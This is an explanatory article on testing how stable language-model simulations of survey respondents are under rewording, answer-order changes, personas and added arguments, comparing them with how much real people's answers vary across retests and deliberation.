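# Testing the stability of opinions simulated by language models: rewording, personas and counterfactual arguments

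## What a simulated opinion is and what a stability test asks

A simulated opinion is a language model's prediction of how a described person or group would answer a question. A researcher gives the model a short description of the person (the persona prompt) and a survey question with its answer options, then records the option the model picks in that role. Repeating this for hundreds or thousands of described people produces a synthetic sample, or silicon sample, which is used in place of real survey respondents.

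Every such prediction depends on a prompt, and a prompt contains many details that have nothing to do with the person, such as the order of the answer options or whether the description is a list or a sentence. A stability test changes the prompt and measures how the answer changes. Some changes, such as reordering the answer options, should not affect the answer. Others, such as adding a new argument against the person's position, should affect it about as much as they affect real people's answers.

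### Origins and present use

The practice took its present form with *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues turned the records of thousands of real survey respondents into first-person life sketches. They gave each sketch to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and compared its answers with the respondents' own. The simulated Republican share of the presidential vote was fairly close to the reported share, at 39.1% against 40.4% in 2012, 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. However, the sketches included party and ideology, which are strong predictors of a vote on their own. Simulated and reported votes agreed 97% of the time among strong partisans in all three elections, but only 53% of the time among pure independents in 2020, little better than chance.

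A few months later, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) published a broader test with less favourable results, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. They then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 of these groups. Most models moved modestly closer to the group they were imitating, but the models that had represented some groups better than others still did.

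Pollsters have since taken up the method, with reservations. Gallup is testing simulated respondents with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe how the partners build these respondents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's survey panel. They say the simulated respondents could be used to try out questionnaire items and test how groups might react to something new, but they rule out using the results for Gallup's published population estimates. Among academics, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, ask whether silicon samples can mimic respondents in pre-election polls for the 2026 US midterms. The Pew Research Center is more sceptical. In its own test, reported by Smith (2026) in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, synthetic surveys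 estimated public opinion poorly, with especially frequent errors for Republicans and Black adults.

### From persona prompt to predicted answer

The example persona is a 58-year-old woman in Ohio who finished high school and leans Republican. The question is whether she supports raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). All the numbers for her below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

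A prompt can describe the person to be simulated in several ways. Argyle and colleagues joined first-person sentences about traits such as ideology, party, race and gender. Santurkar and colleagues tried three other forms: an earlier survey question with the person's answer filled in, a free-text reply to a biographical question, and an instruction to pretend to be such a person. If the facts are the same, the form should not matter.

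Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A researcher can draw one token at random according to those probabilities and count it as the persona's answer, or read the probabilities directly, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Suppose the model puts 0.16, 0.32, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.04 on options 1 to 5, another 0.05 on "refused", and the remaining 0.15 on tokens that aren't answers. The five substantive options add up to 0.80. Dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, which is the model's answer distribution for this persona, with a mean of 2.45. This calculation leaves out refusals because they have no place on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues report them separately as a share of all the listed options, which here is 0.05 out of 0.85, or about 6%.

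A third method is to ask the model to write down a probability for each option. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared this with asking for a single answer, measuring the gap between simulated and human answer distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On the US General Social Survey, the gap ran from 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and from 0.011 to 0.023 with written probabilities. But the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, returned unusable output 85% of the time when asked for probabilities on the long scales of the World Values Survey. A tester therefore has to choose a format first and keep to it, or a difference between formats will look like a difference in opinion.

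The last step goes from personas to a population. A model's training text does not represent social groups in proportion to their numbers, so Argyle and colleagues took their personas from a nationally representative survey and let the survey supply the proportions:

P(answer) = sum over personas of P(answer | persona) × P(persona)

The Ohio persona has a 20% chance of answering 4 or 5. Suppose a second persona, a young Democrat who rents in Chicago, has a 70% chance, and that the population consists of 40% people like the first and 60% people like the second. Estimated support is then 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.70, or 50%. The survey provides P(persona), but nothing in the procedure guarantees that P(answer | persona) is accurate. A stability test examines this second term. Argyle and colleagues expected the distributions of simulated and human answers to match, but did not expect each simulated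 respondent to give the same answer as the person it was based on.

### One change at a time

It helps to write the simulated answer as a function of four inputs:

answer = f(persona, question, context, draw)

The question includes its wording, its options and their order. The context is anything else in the prompt, such as an argument, and is empty in an ordinary survey. The draw is the random choice of a token. Each kind of test changes one input and holds the others fixed. Running the same prompt again changes only the draw. Reversing the answer options changes only the question, and rewriting the Ohio woman's description as a list changes only the persona prompt. Adding a counterfactual argument ("many people who work full time at the current minimum still need food assistance") changes only the context. Testers often cannot fix the draw, so they usually average over many draws or read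 the probabilities instead.

The function f is the model with its settings, and it has to stay the same too, which is easy to overlook when a company updates a model without changing its name. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) asked successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate, as a man or as a woman, how harmful various claims might be. Between the June and November 2023 versions, the simulated men's ratings of claims about abortion changed by 1.25 points, while the simulated women's ratings hardly changed. Anyone who had tested a new prompt across that update would have attributed the model's effect to the prompt.

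A simulated answer should stay the same when a change gives the person no reason to answer differently (invariance). When the change does give a reason, the answer should shift in the right direction and by a plausible amount (responsiveness).

| | Answer stays | Answer moves |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change (options in reverse order) | Passes on invariance | Fails: the presentation affects the answer |
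| Relevant change (a new argument) | Fails if real people would move: rigidity | Passes on responsiveness, if direction and size are plausible |

Testing only one row is a mistake because a useless model can pass it. A model that always answers 2 for the Ohio persona is perfectly invariant, but no argument will change its answer. A model whose answer jumps whenever any character of the prompt changes will react to every argument, but also to every reordering of the options. The definition includes direction and size because a tester who checked only whether the answer moved would count this second model as responsive.

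Neumann and colleagues found milder versions of both. Their test changed the persona's gender, which is relevant to only some questions. Men and women should not differ over the harmfulness of trivial claims such as "A circle is round", but earlier research gave good reason to expect them to differ on claims about abortion. None of the seven model versions met both expectations. In the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, male and female personas' ratings differed by 1.09 to 2.09 points on abortion, but also by 0.20 to 0.38 points on the trivial claims. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large showed no significant difference on either set of claims.

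The verdict on GPT-3.5 is perhaps a little harsh, since it rests on statistical significance and the gaps on trivial claims were several times smaller than those on abortion. GPT-4's failure is more serious, because it understated the difference between men and women on abortion by 0.89 points compared with the ratings Neumann and colleagues collected from real people.

### Noise, reliability and validity

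Before interpreting a change in an answer, a tester has to know how much the answer varies when the prompt stays the same. This variation, called run-to-run noise, can be large. If the software draws the Ohio woman's answer twice from the distribution above, the two answers differ with probability 1 − (0.20² + 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05²), or about 74%. A tester who drew one answer before a rewording and one after would probably see a difference even if the rewording had no effect.

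In practice the noise is often far smaller. Chen and colleagues ran every prompt twice and found that 1.1% of answers on the General Social Survey differed between runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 2.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Such low figures imply that the models usually put nearly all their probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues had observed this directly in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. This consistency is doubtful because many women fit a description such as "58-year-old woman in Ohio who leans Republican", and they do not all agree about the minimum wage.

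Psychologists have long distinguished reliability, how far repeated or equivalent measurements agree, from validity, how far a measurement captures what it should, in this case the views of real people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies both to language models. Running a prompt again checks test-retest reliability, the stability of a score when the same instrument is given to the same respondent twice. Rewording the prompt checks parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between versions that mean the same thing. On one account of validity that Lin draws on, a score is valid only if changes in the thing measured produce changes in the score, which is close to requiring that a simulation be responsive. A simulation can be reliable without being equally valid. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that in a study on plant-based meat, synthetic samples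 became good at reproducing their own results but not equally good at reproducing people's. People also vary when someone asks them the same thing again, so perfect stability is not quite the human standard.

### Three measures of movement

Suppose the tester reads the model's probabilities for the Ohio persona under three prompts: the original, one with the answer options in reverse order, and one with the argument about food assistance added. Each option keeps its number, so 1 always means strong opposition.

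| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.45 | 2 |
| Options reversed | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.45 | 1 |
| Argument added | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.95 | 2 |

The simplest measure is the share of answers that flip. For this persona, reversing the options flips the most likely answer from 2 to 1. If the same happens to 20 personas out of 200, the flip rate is 10%. Chen and colleagues found similar rates when they reversed the options on the General Social Survey, 9.8% for Sonnet and 10.8% for Haiku. These rates can be interpreted only by comparison with the 1.1% and 2.6% of answers that flipped when nothing was changed. A flip rate ignores distance, so a move from 1 to 2 counts the same as a move from 1 to 5. It can also miss a real shift. The argument makes the Ohio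 persona clearly more favourable, but her most likely answer is still 2.

The mean shift is the mean after the change minus the mean before it, here 2.95 − 2.45, or +0.50 scale points. Its sign gives the direction of the shift, so it suits tests that use arguments, where direction matters. However, movements in opposite directions cancel out. Reversing the options moved some probability towards strong opposition and some towards support, and the mean shift was exactly zero.

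A tester can detect changes that leave the mean the same by comparing the whole distributions with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a set of piles of earth on the five scale points, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it moves. On an ordered scale, the tester adds up the probabilities from the left to get the share at or below each point, then sums the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals. The running totals are 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 for the original prompt, and 0.30, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 with the options reversed. The differences are 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so the distance is 0.20 scale points, even though the mean shift was zero. For the argument, the distance is 0.50, the same as the mean shift, because all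 the probability that moved went towards support.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because common alternatives ignore the order of the options. If every human answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores no better on those alternatives than one that always answers "not at all". To compare questions with different numbers of options, they divide the distance by its largest possible value, which is one less than the number of options, and subtract the result from 1. The reversed options then score 1 − 0.20/4, or 0.95. The method assumes that all steps on the scale are equally long, which is debatable for a scale running from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Because the distance can never be negative, noise also pushes it upwards, and two batches of sampled answers to the same prompt will nearly always lie some distance apart.

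## How much people's own answers move

A simulated respondent that gives a different answer the second time may be faulty, or it may be behaving as a real person would. A tester can't tell which without knowing how much real people's answers change, which is more than most readers of opinion polls would guess.

### Asking the same people twice

Researchers usually measure how much people's answers change with a panel, a group of people who answer the same questions on two or more dates. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared Americans' answers about two years apart. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side both times, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy view. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe similar results over six months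 in 1980. On questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services, 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer twice, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

Some recent datasets for building simulations include a retest. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults from interviews and surveys, and asked the same adults to answer again two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, they chose the same option 79.5% of the time. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.76 on questions with ordered options and at 0.88 on yes/no questions. Consistency differed by 5.2 percentage points between the most and least consistent ideological groups, so a single benchmark for everyone is a little crude.

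Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, retested 2,058 people and report an average accuracy of 81.72%. This is slightly higher than Park and colleagues' figure but measures something different, because it gives partial credit for near misses. Someone who answers 4 and later 5 on a seven-point scale scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%, where Park and colleagues would count a mismatch. Random answers score 59% on this measure. The repeated tasks are also mostly experiments on reasoning biases, plus a pricing study, so the figure is weak evidence about attitudes.

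When people answer the same question weeks or years apart, some answers differ because people have changed their minds. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, made this very unlikely by repeating a two-option question within one survey, with a few similar questions in between. Respondents don't seem to notice the repetition. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 people mentioned it. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents gave a different answer the second time. Most of these questions asked people to choose between two options described by lists of attributes, such as two candidates, which is harder than answering an ordinary poll question. In a separate comparison of question types, the share who changed their answer ranged from about zero for gender to 53% for a wordy seven-point question about environmental regulation.

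The last column below adjusts for guessing to make these figures easier to compare. It runs from 0% (no more consistent than guessing) to 100% (perfectly consistent). For Converse's panel, it is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 30%.

| Source | Time between answers | Consistency | Expected from guessing | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converse | about two years | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Zaller and Feldman | six months | 45–55% | 30% | 21–36% |
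| Toubia and colleagues | two to four weeks | 82% (partial credit) | 59% | 55% |
| Park and colleagues | two weeks | 79.5% | 35% | 68% |
| Jenke and King | minutes | 77% | 50% | 54% |

The 68% is probably too high, because it assumes that a guesser picks every option equally often. On many General Social Survey questions, most people share one answer, which makes repeats by chance more common. The kind of question also seems to matter at least as much as the time between answers, since the table shows that people were less consistent over minutes on Jenke and King's questions than over two weeks on the General Social Survey.

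A simulation can match a person's answers more often than her own answers match on a retest, although researchers often treat retest agreement as the upper limit. Suppose a person picks option A with probability p each time, independently. Her two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If everyone had the same p, Jenke and King's 23% disagreement rate would correspond to a p of about 0.87. A model that always predicted A would then match her answer 87% of the time, although her own two answers would match only 77% of the time. That model would be far too stable, because its answer would never change. When Jenke and King gave their survey to 1,500 respondents simulated with Claude, Anthropic's language model, the simulated answers also changed much less often than those of the people they represented.

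### Why the answers differ

Converse's explanation was that many people have no real attitude on many issues and choose almost at random. His evidence was that answers in the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers in the second did. If people changed their minds gradually, answers four years apart should match less well than answers two years apart. Two groups could produce this pattern, one that never changes its answers and one that guesses every time. If 13 in 20 people repeat their answer, this model implies that only 30% hold a position. They always repeat it, and half of the other 70% repeat their answer by luck, which gives 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. Zaller and Feldman note that Converse meant this extreme version only for highly abstract issues.

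The same evidence could also arise if everyone has a fixed attitude and each answer adds a fresh error, because the question is vague or the options don't quite fit. Answers in the first interview would then predict those in the third as well as answers in the second do. On this view, the fault lies with single questions, and the remedy is to average several. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged questions within broad areas such as government involvement in the economy. As they added questions to the average, people's positions became steadily more stable, and could approach the stability of party identification.

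The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, shows why this works. If answers to one question correlate at r between two dates, the average of k equally good questions about the same attitude, with independent errors, correlates at

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.40, averaging five questions gives a reliability of 0.77, and averaging ten gives 0.87. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which used later panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, also found surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods after modelling measurement error. But averaging may recover only a general leaning. The Ohio woman in the running example could lean reliably against government intervention and still have no settled view on a $15 minimum wage. Most simulations predict answers to single questions, which depend only partly on a person's general leaning.

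Zaller and Feldman object that "error" is little more than a name for variation nobody has explained. Their own account starts from what they call considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. It has three axioms:

1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
2. They answer by averaging the considerations that are in mind at that moment.
3. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but recent thoughts have an advantage.

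One respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

To see how much this simple model can explain, suppose the Ohio woman holds ten considerations about the minimum wage, seven against raising it and three in favour. Each time she is asked, she thinks of three at random and sides with the majority of them. She supports the increase if at least two of the three are favourable, which happens in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or 18%. If she is asked twice, her answers will therefore differ 30% of the time, although nothing about her has changed.

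She then reads the argument about food assistance. In the extreme case, it is certain to be one of her three considerations, so she supports the increase if at least one of the other two is favourable. The probability of support rises to 53%. Weeks later, the argument is one of eleven considerations, four of them in favour, and the probability falls to 28%. An argument should therefore have its largest effect straight after people read it, which is when most experiments measure it.

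Zaller and Feldman tested the axioms in a 1987 survey that asked people to talk through their answers. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of people showed some ambivalence when they reported what had gone through their minds as they answered, compared with about 75% when interviewers asked them to stop and think before answering. The balance of the thoughts people reported just after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.70 or higher. This suggests that the thoughts shaped the answers, although people may also have looked for reasons to justify what they had just said.

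Jenke and King doubt that any of these accounts is enough. They compared four questions from a major election survey with versions written to current best practice and found no significant difference in consistency, which counts against the measurement-error account. They also showed people the same priming question before each time they answered. This should have brought similar considerations to mind, but consistency again hardly changed. However, a single priming question controls only a small part of what comes to mind, so this result is only weak evidence against the considerations account.

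Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people choose. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and B one in four, and asked them to vote in four such races. The best strategy is to pick A every time. They classed 45% of respondents as choosing randomly, and the average over eight experiments of this kind was about half. Respondents had nothing at stake in these hypothetical votes, but the same is true of most surveys.

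The dispute matters less for simulation than it might seem, because on all of these accounts a person's answer to a single question is a draw from a distribution, often a wide one. A model that puts 99% of its probability on one option therefore simulates people poorly, whichever account is right.

### Wording and order

Some seemingly harmless changes of wording have large effects on people's answers. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* recounts a classic example from Rugg (1941). One version of a question asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other asked whether it should forbid them. Refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it, yet far more people said no to "allow" than said yes to "forbid". Rugg suggested that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Schuman and Presser found the same asymmetry when they repeated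 the comparison in the 1970s, as reported in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981).

The order of questions can matter even more. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% in another group that was first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. Most of that group favoured letting them in, and the question had presumably made fairness hard to ignore. The 36-point difference is about the size of the Ohio woman's jump from 18% to 53%, and the considerations account explains both in the same way.

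These effects are separate from the noise in repeated answers. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. This might make many more answers pro-life, but if the word appears both times the question is asked, there is no reason to expect people to answer less consistently.

A rewording that seems to preserve a question's meaning can still change people's answers. If a simulation of American adults gave matching answers to "allow" and "forbid" questions, it would be more logical than the people it represents and would predict them badly. A tester also cannot assume that an effect found in one country exists everywhere. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization*, argue that cultural values explain one well-known wording effect. The safest changes for a test of invariance are therefore those that people are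 known not to react to.

### How far arguments move people

An ordinary political argument usually has a small effect compared with the 36 points in the reporters experiment. Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that persuasive information moves people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction and by similar, modest amounts. One of the book's examples is an experiment with an op-ed in favour of a flat tax. If Coppock is right, the op-ed should make both Democrats and Republicans slightly more favourable to the tax and leave the gap between them about as wide as before.

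In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections of factual claims on 10,100 participants across 52 issues and found almost no backfire, in which an unwelcome message pushes people further towards the view it attacks. People can accept a correction without changing their opinion of a policy, so the result is stronger evidence about beliefs than about attitudes. Still, it makes backfire a poor default assumption for a simulation.

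Sometimes arguments do not change people's answers. In *Null Effects of Pro-Democracy Speeches by U.S. Republicans*, Wuttke, Sichart and Foos showed people real speeches that Arnold Schwarzenegger and Mitch McConnell gave after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The speeches did not measurably strengthen commitment to democratic norms, so a simulation whose answers shift after every argument would have got this result wrong.

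In a deliberative poll, the organisers poll a representative sample, provide balanced briefing materials, have people discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. America in One Room brought together 523 Americans in 2019 to discuss national issues, including taxes and benefits, and later editions covered climate policy (2021) and democratic reform (2022). *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) pooled 65 proposals from these three polls and a 2023 poll on AI chatbots. On scales from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by only 0.31 points after deliberation, and the standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13.

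For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 people chat with a language model, most of them about the same America in One Room proposals and the rest about travel. Opinions on the proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points after a chat about them, but this figure ignores direction, so it includes noise. The partisan gap did not shrink, so individual answers can evidently move a lot without narrowing the difference between groups.

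Averages also don't show whether people change rank, from most to least in favour of a proposal. If everyone's support rises by one point, the average rises but the ranking stays the same. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured changes in rank in two large deliberative polls using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of participants who are in the same order before and after deliberation, minus the share whose order reverses. It is 1 if nobody changes rank and about 0 if the second ranking is unrelated to the first.

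In the 2022 poll, the median tau across questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for a control group that only answered the two surveys. In 2023, the medians were 0.327 and 0.385. The share of pairs that reversed is (1 − tau)/2, which gives about 38% for participants and 35% for the control group in 2022, and 34% and 31% in 2023. Deliberation reordered people on more than 90% of the questions in both polls, but it added only about three reversals per hundred pairs to those that occurred in the control group without any discussion.

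The control groups' opinions also became slightly more alike on nearly every question, so part of the narrowing that Hewitt and colleagues report may come from answering twice. Among people who deliberated in 2022, opinions became more varied on 28 of the 71 questions and more alike on the other 43.

Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from a third poll, held in 2021 with US colleges, to see which discussions moved people. They rated each statement from 0 (opposed to the proposal) to 2 (in favour). When a group's average rating was one point higher, its opinion moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants who had stayed silent on that topic still moved 1.2 points further. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples, but new ideas made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and a group that was already coming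 to favour a proposal would also speak well of it.

### What a faithful simulation would do

If simulated people moved as real people do, a tester should find roughly the following:

- Repeated answers from one simulated person differ about a fifth of the time on typical attitude questions. They differ almost never on facts such as gender, and more often on long or complicated questions.
- An average over several questions on one topic is steadier than the answer to any one of them.
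- Answers change with the wordings and question orders that change real answers, such as "allow" and "forbid", and stay put for rewordings that people ignore.
- A single argument produces a small average shift towards its conclusion, among opponents as well as supporters, and sometimes no shift at all. Backfire is rare.
- After a long, balanced discussion the parties move slightly closer together, and opinions spread out on some questions while narrowing on others. Slightly more people change places than would have done so from answering twice.

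## Rewording the question

A survey can ask the Ohio woman the minimum-wage question in many ways without changing its meaning. It can use different words, list "strongly support" first instead of last, or ask for a sentence instead of a number.

Researchers had shown by 2024 that language models are sensitive to changes in how a question is worded or presented. Models of that time changed their answers after typing errors, which people ignore, and tended to favour an option just because it was labelled "A". When a change in wording does affect people's answers, the models' answers often shifted in the opposite direction. Later tests cover newer models and more kinds of change, and some separate causes that were mixed together in the early tests.

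*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tests nine models on questions from the World Values Survey, changing the wording and the answer options in several standard ways. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a public toolkit that automates these changes, and reports how stable each model's responses were under them. The table gives the share of responses that stayed completely stable. The examples apply each change to the minimum-wage question.

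| Change | Example | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question paraphrased | "Should the lowest legal wage go up to $15 an hour?" | 66% | 55% | 36% |
| Scale reversed | 1 now means "strongly support" | 50% | 69% | 37% |
| No middle option | "Neither" disappears | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| Neighbouring key hit | "minimun wage" | 58% | 66% | 40% |
| Random wrong letter | "minimum wkge" | 52% | 68% | 41% |
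| Two letters swapped | "minimum wgae" | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| Synonyms | "increasing" for "raising" | 58% | 60% | 50% |
| No refusal option | "Don't know" disappears | 73% | 76% | 54% |

Kreutner and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. This is clearly true within the Llama family, where almost none of the smallest model's responses were stable. However, Mistral 7B was slightly more robust on average than the largest Llama (64% against 62%), which is ten times its size, so size can't fully explain robustness. All nine models are also well behind current ones. The newer Claude models that Chen and colleagues tested changed only about one answer in ten when the options were listed in reverse order, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

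### Paraphrases

For *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 opinion questions with the help of a language model and gave each one five paraphrases. Five models had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither", without a persona. For each question, Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated the share of paraphrases that received the model's most common answer. This share averaged about 90% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was somewhat lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

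These figures overstate the stability of a model that gives nearly every question the same answer. Suppose a model says "yes" to 90% of questions and "no" to the rest. Its answers to two unrelated questions will match 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. If its answers to originals and paraphrases match 88% of the time, that is only slightly more than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same adjustment for guessing used in the human retests. Here it equals (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. On this measure, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek scored between 0.64 and 0.67, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 scored 0.31.

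Some of the remaining inconsistency may be reasonable. One original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Rent and food are a financial burden too, so a person could easily say yes to one and no to the other. Only one reviewer checked the paraphrases, and a second might have rejected a few.

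Personality questionnaires show similar problems on a larger scale. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, asked 25 open models to agree or disagree with statements, using 250 orders and 100 sets of paraphrases. Changing only the order of the statements moved personality scores by an average of 20% of the scale. Answers from models with more than 400 billion parameters still had a standard deviation above 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Adding paraphrases to the reordering made answers slightly steadier for models below 50 billion parameters, but less steady for the four largest models. A model may therefore give stable answers under one kind of change but not another.

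### The order and direction of the options

All nine models in the study by Rupprecht and colleagues chose an option more often when it came last. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. People also show order effects, but usually modest ones.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the size of these effects with real differences between countries. They asked five leading models of the time 180 questions about values, once with the scale running from "very important" to "not at all important" and once with it reversed. In a separate comparison, the models answered either with a number or with the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often moved the models' answers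 by more than that. Reversing the scale alone could therefore make a model's answers look like those of a different country.

Reversing the answer scale also shifts the model's answers when it plays a persona. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) used the small model Phi-3-mini to simulate ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The reversal moved the groups' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The liberal persona's average fell from 0.48 to 0.26, and the conservative persona's fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

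Liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.04 with the original scale, far less than the effect of reversing it. This comparison is a little unfair because liberals give higher answers to some questions and lower answers to others, so most of the difference disappears in an average over 193 questions. A preference for the last option always pushes answers towards the same end of the scale, so it does not cancel out.

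Williams and colleagues dealt with the problem by reversing the scale for half of the simulated answers. This balances the average but can distort the spread. If a model always picks the last of five options, reversing half the scales makes half its answers 1 and half 5. The average is a plausible 3, but the synthetic sample looks like a population split between the two extremes.

### Removing an option

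Removing the neutral option changes the distribution of answers, because everyone who would have chosen it has to answer differently. In the example distribution for the Ohio persona, the neutral option has 20% of the probability and the two supportive options have 20% combined. If the neutral share is spread in proportion to the other options, support rises to 25%. If it all moves to the supportive side, support doubles to 40%. Either result could be right, and only an experiment that gives real people both versions can show which.

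Khan and colleagues show that a model's answers can depend heavily on whether it is allowed to express no preference. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, asking the model whose lives it would rather save. It ranked some countries above others when it had to take a side, but when it could answer "no preference", it did so every time. This tested the model's own preferences, but forcing a choice in a simulation could similarly give a persona views on matters about which the real person has none.

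Offering a middle option also has a drawback. Six of the nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested chose it significantly more often than other options on five-point scales, and eight did so on eleven-point scales.

### Approve or oppose

Anyone who answers "yes" to "Do you approve of this?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose this?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do this, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The models gave their own judgments, but a simulated respondent also has to answer such questions with "yes" or "no".

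Huang's measure runs from −1, for a model that always says "no" to both questions, to +1, for one that always says "yes" to both. A consistent model scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, scored −0.91, although Huang flags this figure because some of the planned data are missing. The model could favour the word "no" or the last option, which was also "no". With "no" printed first, the score works out at −0.49. The effect of the word is therefore the average of the two scores, −0.70, and the effect of the last position is half the gap between them, 0.21.

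A model can score near zero and still be biased. GPT-5.6-Luna, again without reasoning, scored only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, the model strongly favoured whichever option affirmed what the question asked, with a pull of 0.42. In the yes/no version, a preference for the word "no" had presumably cancelled this out.

The effect of rewording also depends on how difficult the question is. When a model clearly favoured one side of a dilemma, it gave the same verdict under both wordings, and most of the bias appeared where it was nearly undecided. A tester who uses only questions on which a persona has an obvious position will therefore overestimate how stable the simulation is. The Ohio woman's view on the minimum wage is a better test than her view on whether murder should be legal.

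### The format of the answer

Kreutner and colleagues compared eight ways of getting an answer, using ten open models and about 32 million simulated responses to US and German surveys. They measured the gap between simulated and human answers as the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Asking the model to write a probability for each option, rather than choose a single option, reduced the gap by 0.168 on one US survey and 0.074 on another. The reduction was smaller on two German surveys, and not statistically significant on the more recent one. Reading the model's own probabilities for the first token increased the gap by 0.147 and 0.194 on the German surveys, and Kreutner and colleagues advise against this method.

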